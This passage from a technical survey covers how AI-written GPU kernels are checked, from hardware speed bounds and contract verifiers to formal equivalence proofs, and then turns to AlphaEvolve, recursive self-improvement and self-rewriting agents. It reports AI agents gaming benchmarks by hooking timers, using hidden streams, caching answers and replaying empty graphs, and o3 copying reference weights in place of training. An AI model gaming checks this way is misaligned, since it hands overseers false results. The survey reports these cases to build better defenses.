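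A GPU's memory bandwidth sets a minimum run time for a kernel, because the GPU has to read the input from main memory and write the output back. A kernel that must move 4 GB on a GPU with a bandwidth of 2 TB/s takes at least 2 ms. If an evaluator reports 0.1 ms, which would require 40 TB/s, it is clear without checking the output that either the kernel skipped some of the work or the timing is wrong.

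Arithmetic sets a second limit. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, a benchmark that NVIDIA released in March, combine the two:

minimum time = max(operations / peak operations per second, bytes moved / bandwidth)

The formula uses the larger of the two times, not their sum, because a GPU can calculate and move data at the same time. NVIDIA calls the result the "speed of light".

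*SOLAR* (Huang, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool that derives these bounds. A language model translates a PyTorch program into simple loops, and SOLAR runs both versions to check that their outputs match. Ordinary code then counts the operations and bytes. The bounds therefore depend on sampled tests, which can miss a wrong translation if the inputs don't expose it.

In one example, a program multiplies a 256×256 input by a 256×512 matrix of weights, adds a bias, and multiplies the result by a 512×64 matrix. With a separate kernel for each stage, the program moves 2.03 MB of data and needs at least 1.00 microseconds on an H100. Fusing the two stages cuts the traffic to 0.99 MB. Arithmetic then takes longer than moving the data, and the minimum time falls to 0.82 microseconds.

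This bound applies only to the calculation as the PyTorch program arranges it. A kernel that multiplies the two weight matrices together first gets the same answer in exact arithmetic with about 30% of the operations. The arithmetic then takes about 0.25 microseconds and moving the data about 0.49, so a correct kernel could beat the supposed minimum of 0.82.

SOLAR also uses only the sizes of the matrices, not the values in them, so it would presumably set the minimum too high for KernelBench's diagonal matrix task, where almost every entry is zero. Huang and colleagues have seen no kernel beat a bound so far. If one does, Lin and colleagues treat that as a reason to inspect both the kernel and the bound.

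### Wrong kernels at believable speeds

A bound cannot detect a wrong kernel that takes a plausible amount of time. The kernel in the first example would pass if it read all its input and generated 4 GB of traffic in 2.5 ms, even if the answers it wrote were wrong. The softmax kernel that misled Agarwal and colleagues for two days would probably have passed too, since its speedup was only 1.741×. The false ReLU kernel, with its 374× speedup, would have failed.

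False speedups are harder to detect when the baseline is slow, because larger speedups are physically possible. If the baseline takes 20 ms and the minimum is 2 ms, for example, a kernel could be up to 10× faster. *CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that on SOL-ExecBench, a perfect kernel would be about 10 times as fast as the baseline for ordinary operations and 38 times as fast for low-precision ones. A false 5× speedup would therefore often look reasonable.

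### How SOL-ExecBench scores and isolates kernels

SOL-ExecBench has 235 problems taken from 124 AI models, most of them with 16 input sizes, and targets NVIDIA's B200 GPU. Its score measures how close a kernel comes to the bound:

S = (T_b − T_min) / ((T − T_min) + (T_b − T_min))

Here T is the kernel's time, T_b the baseline's and T_min the bound. A kernel as fast as the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the bound scores 1. If the baseline takes 6 ms and the bound is 2 ms, a kernel that takes 3 ms scores 4/(1 + 4) = 0.8. If the bound were 0.5 ms, the same 2× speedup would score only 0.69, because more room for improvement would remain.

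The baselines are PyTorch programs that NVIDIA's own AI agents optimised. While producing them, the agents often cheated. NVIDIA's checks rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5%, and four tricks account for most of these:

| Trick | Submissions | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating in a shorter number format than the task specifies | 259 | Tighter tolerances |
| Replacing the functions that measure time | 134 | Checking those functions' memory addresses before and after the run |
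| Putting work on a second stream, a queue of GPU tasks that the timer doesn't watch | 100 | Allowing only one stream |
| Storing the answer during the correctness check and returning it during timing | 67 | Giving every run fresh copies of the inputs at new addresses |

One program exploited a feature that records GPU work so that it can be replayed with little overhead. During recording, the program calculated the right answer and left it in the output memory. The recording was empty, so each timed replay did nothing and finished almost instantly.

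The evaluator now compiles and runs each submission in a separate process, so one submission cannot affect the next. It fixes the GPU's clock speed, empties the cache before every timed run, tests several sets of random inputs, and rejects outputs that are all zeros when the correct answer isn't. A language model also reads the code for tricks that automatic rules might miss. These checks disadvantage a few legitimate kernels that would run faster with several streams. People review any kernel that might become a new baseline, because agents still find new exploits.

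### CompoundingKernel's results

CompoundingKernel, a system from Amazon, had the highest score on three of SOL-ExecBench's four leaderboards on 11 November 2026. Across 209 problems, its kernels were faster than NVIDIA's baselines by a geometric mean of 4.40× and a median of 3.78×. NVIDIA's site checked and timed the kernels, but Qu and colleagues calculated these averages themselves, and no outside group appears to have confirmed them.

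The speedup again depends heavily on the baseline. On Amazon's machines, the 10 November kernels were 11.2 times as fast as torch.compile, but they were only 4.47 times as fast as NVIDIA's baselines, with most of the timings taken from NVIDIA's site. Amazon's GPUs ran at a higher clock speed, and torch.compile was about half as fast as NVIDIA's baseline.

All the agents use Claude Opus 5.5, whose weights don't change. For each problem, a controller agent reads an archive of every correct kernel so far, picks one and suggests a change. Another agent then writes and tests the new version. The controller can pick a slow kernel if its design looks promising. On one problem, an agent rewrote part of a kernel with a 9.71× speedup for the B200's newest hardware, and the speedup fell to 1.52×. Two versions later it was 13.97×, and a descendant reached 27.36× on Amazon's machines.

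Amazon added its own checks, including extra input sizes, extreme values and a search for memory errors. On another problem, the fastest early kernel had a 5.73× speedup and passed the official tests, but its rounding errors grew too large at other sizes. Fixing this reduced the speedup to 4.17×. The search continued from the corrected version and reached 15.20×, or 11.88× on NVIDIA's site.

Automatic checks still missed some problems. A code review rejected one kernel that had passed every automatic check but fell back on an existing library. Its replacement ran at only 0.30× the baseline's speed. Such reviews are hard to do by hand because the median kernel is about 7,000 lines long. Qu and colleagues say their kernels were tested but not proved correct.

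### Contracts beyond matching outputs

An ordinary test specifies only what a kernel should return for the inputs it tries. Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, published in August, add twelve "contracts", properties that any replacement for a PyTorch operation should have. For example, a kernel should:

- work for other input sizes, for very large and very small values, and in different number formats
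- return exactly the same bytes on five runs with the same input
- return NaN and infinity in the same places as PyTorch does
- keep running totals in 32 bits even if its inputs have only 16
- calculate correct gradients, if training will use them
- fit within the GPU's registers and memory.

Some of these checks need no tolerance because they compare bytes or the positions of special values. For sums, the tolerance is roughly 4 · ε · √N · scale, where N is the number of terms, ε is the precision of the number format, and scale reflects the size of the values. For 4,096 single-precision numbers, this is about 0.00003 times the scale. The tolerance shrinks when the values are small, unlike KernelBench's fixed 0.01.

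Shah and Shrestha tested 2,638 kernels from the training examples that Dr. Kernel's developers had released. All had passed the developers' checks, and KernelBench's original test accepted 93.7%. But 62.1% broke at least one contract, and 39.5% failed in a way that did not depend on a tolerance.

The 39.5% figure falls to 8.7% without the contract on how a kernel handles NaN and infinity. CUDA's fmaxf function ignores NaN if its other input is a number, so a ReLU written with it turns NaN into 0, while PyTorch's returns NaN. Shah and Shrestha count this as a fault because NaN often signals that a training run has gone wrong, and hiding it lets the damage spread. A user whose data never contains NaN might reasonably disagree.

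Other faults are harder to defend. One matrix multiplication kernel reused the same output memory on every call, so a second call could overwrite the first result. This shortcut produced its recorded speedup of 4.04×. Shah and Shrestha also examined 31 kernels that KernelBench accepted and their verifier rejected. They judged that 16 were clearly broken, 8 would pass or fail depending on the chosen tolerance, and 7 were outside the scope of the audit, so some of the verifier's rejections are probably too harsh.

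### Using the contracts as a reward

Shah and Shrestha then used the verifier to train models by reinforcement learning. By default, a kernel that broke a contract received a reward of at most 0.1, while a correct one received at least 0.5, however slow it was. A fast but wrong kernel therefore could not score higher than a correct one, as long as the verifier detected the error.

In the first experiment, the model chose only launch settings, which cannot change the answer. It found settings 1.167 times as fast as the default on long sequences. A simple rule that Shah and Shrestha had already written by hand found the same optimum.

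In the second experiment, the model edited the kernel's source code. None of its 320 attempts produced a faster correct kernel:

| Result | Attempts |
|---|---|
| The edit could not be applied, because the model misquoted the lines to replace | 208 |
| Passed every contract but was no faster | 52 |
| Gave a kernel that broke a contract | 37 |
| Failed to run | 19 |
| Failed for reasons unrelated to the edit | 4 |

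The best kernel ran at 0.183× the baseline's speed, which is more than five times slower. This is weak evidence that better kernels are hard to find, since almost two-thirds of the attempts failed at copying text. CompoundingKernel's agents also write source code under strict checks, and they found many faster kernels.

### Random tests in exact arithmetic

Ordinary tests need a tolerance because of rounding, but a checker can avoid rounding by using a different kind of number. Mirage, a superoptimiser for GPU programs developed at Carnegie Mellon University, runs both programs on random whole numbers modulo a prime p, keeping only the remainder after dividing by p. These remainders form a finite field, in which addition, subtraction, multiplication and division (except by zero) are exact.

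Suppose the reference computes (a + b)·c and p = 101. One candidate computes a·c + b·c, which is correct, and another computes a·c + b, which is not. For a = 30, b = 50 and c = 7:

| Program | Ordinary result | Remainder modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|
| (a + b)·c | 560 | 55 |
| a·c + b·c | 560 | 55 |
| a·c + b | 260 | 58 |

The wrong candidate could still pass by luck. It differs from the reference by b·c − b = b(c − 1), which is zero if b = 0 or c = 1, as in 201 of the 10,201 possible pairs of b and c (1.97%). In general, if the difference between two programs is a nonzero polynomial of degree d over the field, random inputs make it zero with probability at most d/p. Here the limit is 2/101, or 1.98%. Five independent tests reduce that limit to about 1 in 300 million.

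The prime has to be large compared with the degree. For example, x^101 equals x modulo 101 for every whole number x, so no test modulo 101 can distinguish the two. Two formulas also give identical results modulo 101 if every coefficient of their difference is a multiple of 101.

Exponentials need a second prime because powers repeat. Modulo 7, the powers of 2 are 2, 4, 1, 2, 4, 1 and so on, so only the exponent's remainder modulo 3 matters. Mirage therefore keeps a separate remainder, modulo the second prime, for numbers inside an exponent. The result of an exponential has no second remainder, so Mirage cannot check a program that puts one exponential inside another. The simple d/p limit also needs a more complicated argument when a program uses division or exponentials.

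The method doesn't cover ReLU, maximum, sorting or anything else that compares values, because remainders have no meaningful order. Modulo 101, −1 and 100 are the same number, but ReLU should replace the first with 0 and keep the second. It also doesn't check for rounding errors or data races in the finished kernel.

### Formal proofs of equivalence

Volta, the checker that Driscoll and colleagues built, can prove that two kernels are equivalent without any chance of a lucky match. It runs each kernel on symbols instead of numbers and obtains a formula for every output. For a softmax of two numbers x and y, a simple kernel gives

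e^x / (e^x + e^y)

The kernel in FlashAttention first subtracts the larger number, m:

e^(x−m) / (e^(x−m) + e^(y−m))

Multiplying the top and bottom of the second formula by e^m gives the first, so the two are equal. Driscoll and colleagues proved that a computer can always decide whether such identities hold for a broad class involving polynomials and exponentials. Volta took less than three minutes on every kernel they tested, including convolutions, matrix multiplications and attention.

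Mathematically equal formulas can still give different results on a GPU. If x and y are both 100, e^100 is too large for a 32-bit floating-point number, so the simple kernel divides infinity by infinity and returns NaN, while FlashAttention's returns the correct 0.5. Volta's proof assumes exact real-number arithmetic, in which the two kernels are equivalent.

Volta also looks for data races. It runs the threads one after another until each reaches a barrier, a point where threads wait for each other, and records which memory each thread reads and writes. If one thread writes to a location that another uses before the barrier, Volta reports a race. Driscoll and colleagues proved that if one order of running the threads has no race, every order gives the same result, so Volta doesn't have to try the many other orders.

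This works only if the input sizes, the memory addresses and the direction of every branch are known in advance. Many AI kernels meet these conditions because programmers write them for fixed sizes, but a proof for one size does not apply to others. Volta also compares the kernels one block of threads at a time, so it cannot check optimisations that move work between blocks.

### ProofWright and the limits of coverage

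*ProofWright* (Chatterjee, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to help with the proofs. For memory safety and data races, the model adds notes to the CUDA code stating which memory each thread may use. VerCors, an existing verification tool, then checks these notes with a solver. A thread needs a full permission to write to a location and a fraction of one to read it, and the permissions for any location may never add up to more than one full permission. Two threads therefore cannot both write to the same location between barriers.

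To prove equivalence, ProofWright translates the PyTorch program into Rocq, the proof tool formerly called Coq. The language model writes a mathematical description of the CUDA kernel and a proof that this description matches the PyTorch program. In one example, ProofWright proved that (x + |x|)/2 equals ReLU. VerCors must then confirm that the CUDA code follows the description. Mistakes by the model should make a proof fail, but for now a person checks the translation from Rocq into VerCors annotations.

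On KernelBench's Level 1, ProofWright proved memory safety and freedom from data races for 74% of kernels, but equivalence for only 14%, all of them simple operations that treat each number separately. It took about three minutes per kernel on average. Its mathematical definitions use integers or real numbers, so the equivalence proofs don't cover rounding either. The model also often fixes the number of threads per block, for example at 256, to make a proof easier, and the result then applies only to launches with that number.

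New hardware further limits what proof tools can cover. On NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, such as the B200, separate units copy data and multiply matrices while the rest of the kernel continues. If the kernel doesn't wait for them correctly, it may read unfinished results. Before starting their main search, Qu and colleagues looked for a proof tool that modelled these operations and found none. The best candidate would have covered about 16% of SOL-ExecBench's problems. Instructions for the new copying unit appear in 72% of their final kernels.

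The original Volta has the same gap, because Driscoll and colleagues designed it for barriers and left out asynchronous operations of this kind. Newer work includes *The Output-Space Hypothesis* (2026), on checking tensor programs by enumeration, and *Racer* (2026), which uses symbolic equivalence checking to find bugs in GPU kernels.

### What each check rules out and what it costs

| Check | What a pass rules out | What may still be wrong | Cost |
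|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware bound | Impossibly short times, if the bound is right | Any error at a plausible speed | One calculation per problem and input size |
| SOL-ExecBench's evaluator | Known timing tricks and large errors on the tested inputs | Other inputs and new tricks | Exclusive use of a GPU, plus a code review by a language model |
| Contracts | The listed faults on the tested inputs | The same faults on other inputs | Many more runs per kernel |
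| Finite-field test | A different formula, except with a small, known probability | Rounding, data races and faults in the final code | A few runs in whole-number arithmetic |
| ProofWright's safety proof | Data races and invalid memory access, under stated conditions | Wrong values | About three minutes on average |
| Volta's equivalence proof | A different formula, data races and deadlocks, for fixed sizes | Rounding, overflow and differences between the model and the hardware | Under three minutes on the kernels tested |

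The slower checks make sense only for promising candidates. Chatterjee and colleagues suggest using ProofWright late in a search, on kernels that have already passed ordinary tests. Amazon's agents at first ran the extra tests themselves, which took an estimated quarter of their reserved GPU time. Qu and colleagues then limited these tests mainly to kernels that set a new speed record for their problem. After this change, only about 1 in 40 candidates had the extra tests, but these included 94.9% of the record-setting kernels, of which 1.8% failed. A faulty kernel that never set a record could stay in the archive, where the controller might choose it as the starting point for the next kernel.

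## AlphaEvolve and AI systems that speed up their own training

AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which language models repeatedly rewrite a program and an evolutionary search keeps the promising versions. Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer worked in a similar way, but Google uses AlphaEvolve's results in its own data centres. One result speeds up a kernel used to train Gemini, the family of models AlphaEvolve uses to write code. Google reports that the faster kernel cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

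### How the search works

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe what the user has to supply: a working program, marks around the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and an evaluator that returns one or more scores. The search then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a program from a store of earlier versions, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt from their code and scores, plus any background the user has provided, such as equations or papers.
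3. Gemini replies with edits, each of which quotes a block of the current code and gives a replacement.
4. The evaluator runs the edited program, and the store keeps promising versions with their scores.

In 2025, AlphaEvolve used Gemini 2.0 Flash to write most of its candidate programs because it was fast, while the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally contributed better ones. The evaluator can test candidates in stages, rejecting bad ones with a small test before running tests that need more computing. AlphaEvolve usually needs only thousands of candidates, whereas FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system, needed millions. AlphaEvolve can therefore spend around 100 hours of computing on a single candidate.

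A search that only edited its best program could easily get stuck, so AlphaEvolve's program store combines two older ideas for keeping variety. MAP-Elites sorts programs by their features and keeps good examples of each type, while an island model runs several populations side by side. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) gives the settings for a similar system, DeepEvolve. DeepEvolve rates each program from 0 to 1 for performance, complexity and difference from the other programs, then divides each scale into ten. A program rated 0.87, 0.15 and 0.42 goes into cell (8, 1, 4) of a grid with 1,000 cells. Some of the programs in the next prompt come from neighbouring cells, so they aren't always the top scorers. DeepEvolve also keeps up to 25 programs spread over five islands.

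Novikov and colleagues removed parts of AlphaEvolve one at a time, and each removal made it worse at finding ways to multiply matrices. For example, it did worse when it restarted from the same program every time or used only a small language model. However, a stronger model isn't always better value. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) compared two models whose prices differed by a factor of 15 to 30. On one fairly easy problem, the cheaper model needed only about twice as many calls as the other and beat the published record for a few dollars. On a harder problem, it never found the most elaborate constructions.

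Writing the evaluator can be the user's hardest job. In mathematics, the score follows from the question, and Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours to set up a problem. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of AlphaEvolve's users, describes experts who spent many months finding out which constraints and rewards would lead the system to valid solutions.

A high score can also be misleading. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of four similar systems, though not of AlphaEvolve itself. The most common type of edit changed numerical settings, and about 30% of added lines were exact copies of lines deleted earlier. Two of the four systems overfitted to the visible tests on at least 30% of the programming contest problems. In one case, a program's score rose on the visible tests but fell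 by 1,610 rating points on the hidden tests.

### Four programs at Google

Google guarded against such failures by checking AlphaEvolve's programs separately from the search. Novikov and colleagues report four results from Google's own systems, including its TPUs (Tensor Processing Units), the chips it designs for AI:

| Program | Gain | Evaluator during the search | Separate check |
|---|---|---|---|
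| Rule that assigns jobs to machines | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity | Simulator using past workloads | Recent workloads that the search had not seen |
| Rule that picks block sizes for a Gemini kernel | Kernel 23% faster on average | Running time on real TPUs, for half of the collected matrix sizes | The other half of the sizes |
| FlashAttention code for GPUs | Kernel 32% faster, surrounding code 15% faster | Running time, plus comparison with the original code on random inputs | Experts confirmed that the code was correct for all inputs |
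| Arithmetic circuit in a TPU | Unnecessary bits removed, with no figure for the saving | Aimed at less chip area and power, but no details given | Verification and review by the chip's designers |

The first rule belongs to Borg, the software that schedules jobs in Google's data centres. A machine can run out of memory while many of its processors are idle, and no further job can then use them. Let c be the share of a machine's free processors that a new job would take, and m the share of its free memory. AlphaEvolve's rule gives the machine a score of

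−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and Borg favours machines with high scores. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 GB of memory. One machine has 4 processors and 16 GB free, so c and m are both 0.5 and the score is −3. Another has 20 processors and 10 GB free, so c = 0.1, m = 0.8 and the score is about −9. The second machine would be left with 18 free processors but only 2 GB of memory, so the rule prefers the first.

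Borg applies the rule only to machines that can run the job, so a bad rule could waste capacity but not send a job to a machine where it doesn't fit. MLGO's learned inlining policy is safe for the same reason. After Google deployed the rule in all its data centres, measurements matched the simulator's results.

The Gemini result is similar. AlphaEvolve wrote a rule that takes the dimensions of the matrices and returns block sizes for the kernel, without changing the kernel's arithmetic. The kernel therefore stays correct by construction, and the language model could not gain speed by skipping part of the multiplication. An ordinary autotuner could also find good sizes, but it would have to search again whenever the dimensions changed. Google compared AlphaEvolve's rule with one written by its own experts.

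With FlashAttention, AlphaEvolve had much more freedom because it edited the intermediate code that Google's compiler produces. Such an edit can change the kernel's output, and random tests might not reveal the change. Novikov and colleagues say experts "rigorously confirmed" the final code but don't explain how, so it is unclear how this check compares with a formal proof. Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), describes the kernel's speedup as "up to" 32.5%, which suggests that 32% was a best case.

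The circuit is the weakest evidence of the four. The tools that later turn its description into logic gates made the same saving independently, so the chip would probably have had it anyway.

### Google's results from 2026

A year later, Google DeepMind reported in *AlphaEvolve* (2026) that the system had become a regular tool for designing TPUs. Google said that the next generation of TPUs would contain a circuit proposed by AlphaEvolve, which Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, called counterintuitive. It also said that AlphaEvolve had taken two days to find better rules for managing caches, a task that used to take people months. In Spanner, Google's database, AlphaEvolve cut the data written to storage for each request by 20%. Its ideas for the compiler reduced the storage software takes up by nearly 9%.

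Customers also reported gains in training. Klarna, a payments company, doubled the training speed of one of its largest transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Schrödinger, which makes chemistry software, sped up the training and running of its models by about 4×. All these figures come from the companies themselves, and the announcement does not describe the baselines or checks in detail.

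Google published far more detail about one project from the same month. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, Gorantala, Tong and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to optimise a kind of encryption that lets a computer process data without decrypting it. Within 24 hours, on 100 TPUs, AlphaEvolve sped up three operations by 2.5×, 1.31× and 1.18× over expert-written code.

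In the operation with the 2.5× speedup, AlphaEvolve's most effective single change was to remove a step that converted certain numbers into 8-bit integers, which is slow on this chip. The conversion was unnecessary because the numbers were already in a 16-bit format that represents every whole number from 0 to 255 exactly, and they never leave that range. With a wider range of inputs, the same edit could introduce errors.

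The evaluator encrypted random inputs, ran the new code, decrypted the outputs and compared them with the right answers. For the other two operations, it used hidden inputs with known results. A person reviewed the best program before it went into the library. Gorantala and colleagues say that automatically checking whether programs are equivalent is an unsolved problem for this code. CryptOpt has such a check, but only for short routines on ordinary processors.

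MaxKernel, another Google system, uses a team of agents to plan, write, debug, test and time TPU kernels. In May 2026, Google released an early version that needed human guidance, and it later added modes that run without it. *Google MaxKernel Boosts TPU Throughput by 2.32x* (Voss, 2026) reports Google's figures from a paper updated on 2 November. On eight production kernels, MaxKernel's versions were on average 2.32 times as fast as human-written ones. On a DeepSeek attention kernel, the time fell only from 3.12 to 2.856 milliseconds, a speedup of 1.09×.

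MaxKernel also ran 1.58 times as fast as Google's compiler on JAXBench, a set of 50 TPU tasks. According to *MaxKernel* (2026), 33 tasks are adapted from KernelBench and the other 17 from widely used language models. *JAXBench* (2026) describes larger problem sizes than those in an earlier TPU benchmark, which should make the timings more meaningful. JAXBench's evaluator still checks correctness by running kernels on 16-bit inputs. No outside group appears to have confirmed MaxKernel's speedups.

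### What a faster kernel saves overall

A kernel's speedup says little about the whole program unless one also knows how much of the time the kernel takes. The saving is

share of running time saved = kernel's share × (1 − 1/speedup)

If several kernels become faster, their savings add up. The formula closely matches the result of the encryption project. One step, called blind rotation, took 9.4 of the operation's 10 milliseconds, and AlphaEvolve cut it to 3.5. The formula gives a saving of 94% × (1 − 3.5/9.4) = 59%, which would leave 4.1 milliseconds, and Gorantala and colleagues report 4.

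The Gemini kernel had a much smaller share. Google says that it became 23% faster and that training time fell by 1%. If 23% faster means a speedup of 1.23×, then

kernel's share = 1% / (1 − 1/1.23) = 5.3%

If the 23% speedup means 23% less running time, the kernel's share of training time is 4.3%. Either way, the kernel took roughly 5% of Gemini's training time, though this estimate is imprecise because the 1% saving is a rounded figure. A second 23% speedup would save less time than the first because the kernel now takes up a smaller share of training.

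Agarwal and colleagues found that an output of zeros could pass some KernelBench tests. They also measured how much time AI programs spend in kernels that a language model might usefully replace. They counted simple operations such as normalisation, softmax and table lookups as replaceable, and treated NVIDIA's library kernels for matrix multiplication and convolution, as well as FlashAttention, as already optimal.

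| Program | Time in kernels counted as optimal | Time in replaceable kernels |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 70 billion weights, running | 85.9% | 8.9% |
| Transformer with 14 billion weights, training | 64.4% | 16.1% |
| Transformer with 14 billion weights, running | 79.8% | 16.8% |
| Recommender, training | 32.5% | 41.9% |
| Image classifier (ResNet-50), running | 36.8% | 46.1% |
| Image classifier (ResNet-50), training | 29.0% | 55.3% |
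| Recommender, running | 37.4% | 58.2% |

The replaceable share was smaller in the larger transformer, where four matrix multiplication kernels took 82.8% of the time. Recommenders, which choose what to show a user, spend much more time looking up entries in large tables. In training the smaller transformer, updating the weights took another 18.2% of the time. That step reads and writes 88 GB and already ran about as fast as the GPU's memory allows.

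To estimate a realistic saving, Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.6 write 12 kernels for recommenders. Five beat the baseline, with a median speedup of 1.552×. For the running recommender, the saving would be 58.2% × 5/12 × (1 − 1/1.552), or 8.6%. For transformers, they conclude the realistic limit is roughly 1%, though their table lists up to 2.49%. The higher numbers appear to use the success rate from the recommender kernels. If GPT-5.6's KernelBench results were used instead, the saving would be 0.7% to 1.3%.

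The low estimate for transformers holds only if nobody can improve the kernels in the "optimal" column. AlphaEvolve's largest gains at Google were in these operations, matrix multiplication and FlashAttention. If a 1.23× speedup were possible for everything in that column, the largest transformer would run in about 16% less time. However, Google's baselines were its own kernels and settings, and these results don't show that NVIDIA's libraries have as much room for improvement. All the profiles also come from one type of GPU, with one input size each.

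### Speeding up training code as a test

Anthropic tests its Claude models by giving them code that trains a small AI model and asking them to make it faster. The score is the speedup over the original code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports two widely quoted speedups, about 3× in May 2025 and about 52× in April 2026. No outside group appears to have repeated these results.

The rise from 3× to 52× is good evidence that the models became better at finding inefficiencies, provided that the faster code still does the training. A score of 52× doesn't mean that Claude's own training became 52 times faster. If the faster code does the same calculations, the original must have run at less than 2% of the speed the machine could reach, and code that engineers have already tuned leaves much less to gain.

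METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's o3 on speeding up a script that fine-tunes a language model, meaning that it trains an existing model further. The script's final weights have to match those of a reference model almost exactly, with the differences across all the weights adding up to less than 5.3. A script can pass this test by copying the reference weights and skipping the training. METR reported that o3 cheated in nearly every run of this task, and that changing the instructions hardly helped.

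This finding shows that comparing the final weights is not enough when the model can access the answer. One remedy would be to run the submitted script on new data and compare the result with reference weights that the script cannot access. The finding isn't evidence that Anthropic's 52× figure is false, because it is about a different company's model on a different task.

### Do the gains compound?

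Saving 1% of a training run is a useful one-time gain, but gains compound only if the next model can find further improvements more easily. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes this a criterion for recursive self-improvement, requiring each system in a sequence to help produce a successor that can make a comparable improvement with less work or a larger one with the same resources.

AlphaEvolve meets part of this criterion. It works better with stronger models, and it cut the time needed to optimise a kernel from months of engineering to days of computing. But Google has not shown that the 1% saving made the next Gemini better at optimising code. AlphaEvolve's search procedure also stays the same from one Gemini to the next, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine edits its own source code.

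Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how strong the feedback would have to be. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when training a model to a given level takes half as much computing. Let C be the capability of the best models. The strength of the feedback is

E = (effect of A on the rate of improvement in A) + (effect of C on that rate) × (effect of A on C)

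Each effect is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. The first term measures how much earlier discoveries make later ones easier or harder, and the second measures how much AI helps researchers. If E is greater than 1, progress accelerates without extra researchers or computers.

If A doubles and E = 0.6, A improves 2^0.6 ≈ 1.5 times as fast in absolute terms. Because A is also twice as large, its percentage growth rate falls to 76% of what it was. AI can therefore speed up research without setting off a lasting acceleration. If E = 1.2, the percentage growth rate becomes 15% higher than it was.

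Cunningham and colleagues measure AI capability with an index from Epoch AI, a research institute, that combines many benchmarks. They calculate that each extra point on the index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15% to sustain an acceleration. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared. By this estimate, the feedback is too weak to sustain an acceleration, though they say it has been getting stronger.

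Faster kernels look like a particularly weak source of compounding, because the hardware sets a limit. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a kernel that runs at 50% efficiency can become at most twice as fast. Work that AI doesn't speed up sets another limit. If a process has two stages that each take an hour, and AI makes one of them ten times as fast, the total falls from 120 minutes to 66. However fast that stage gets, the total can't fall below 60 minutes. Progress of this kind can therefore be rapid for a short time and then stop.

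Other algorithmic improvements have been far larger. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given capability in the main stage of training falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a 1% saving equals about three days of normal progress.

It is unclear whether AI systems can keep finding improvements once the easy ones are gone. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples, and note that several researchers think agents are only reaching the low-hanging fruit. Anthropic's training task fits this view if the original code left many easy improvements to find. Stronger models could find improvements that today's models cannot.

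The case for compounding is stronger when it includes more than kernels. AI systems might also find better training methods, where the room for improvement has no obvious limit as low as it does for kernels. Training methods are harder to evaluate, since testing one may take a long training run, while a kernel can be timed in seconds. Better models can also bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this revenue loop in a later version of their model, but leave it out of their main estimate because they expect it to work more slowly.

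The estimate is rough. Two of the paper's authors, writing about an earlier version in July for METR (2026), called its calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They listed many bottlenecks that could make an acceleration fizzle out, including shortages of data and of computing for experiments. But they did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

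Better data from AI companies would narrow the range. Cunningham and colleagues would like them to publish what share of technical advances their models produce and how much they spend on each part of their research. The team found no public data on the computing power used to run AI models as researchers.

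## Agents that rewrite their own source code

AlphaEvolve edits other programs while its own search procedure stays the same. Some agents edit their own source code. An optimised kernel has to match its reference program, but a new version of an agent is meant to be better than the old one. Improvement is much harder to define or check than a match.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a theoretical machine that can change any part of its own code, but only after proving that the change is worthwhile. The machine starts with two programs. One acts in the world using any ordinary learning method, and the other searches for proofs. The aim is to maximise the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life:

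u = E[ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) ]

where r(t) is the reward at step t and T is the last step. The proof searcher tries pairs of a possible rewrite and a possible proof. When it proves that making a rewrite now gives a higher u than leaving the code alone, the machine makes the rewrite, which can replace even the proof searcher.

The machine doesn't automatically take the first small gain, because leaving the code alone includes continuing the search. Suppose it has 1,000 hours left and earns 10 units an hour. Rewrite A would raise this to 12 immediately but delete the proof searcher, for a total of 12,000. If the search would otherwise find a rewrite worth 20 an hour after another 100 hours, leaving the code alone is worth 100 × 10 + 900 × 20 = 19,000. Provided its axioms are true, the machine can't prove that A is better.

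Those axioms have to describe the hardware, the initial code, the rewards and how the environment responds. Nobody can supply them for a practical agent. If the agent uses a language model, a proof would have to cover how a model with billions of weights responds to a changed prompt, and which tasks users will give it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, point out that even an extra testing tool can confuse an agent if the tool suits a different setup.

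Schmidhuber also accepts two limits that better axioms would not remove. Any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine has to ignore some useful changes. It also can't use an improvement if finding the proof takes more time or memory than it has.

### STOP: an improver that improves itself

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, replaced the proof with measured results. Their "improver" is a short Python program that takes a task's scoring function and a first solution, asks a language model for better solutions, and returns the best one. Since the improver is itself a program, it can also work on its own code:

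I_t = I_(t−1)(û, I_(t−1), L)

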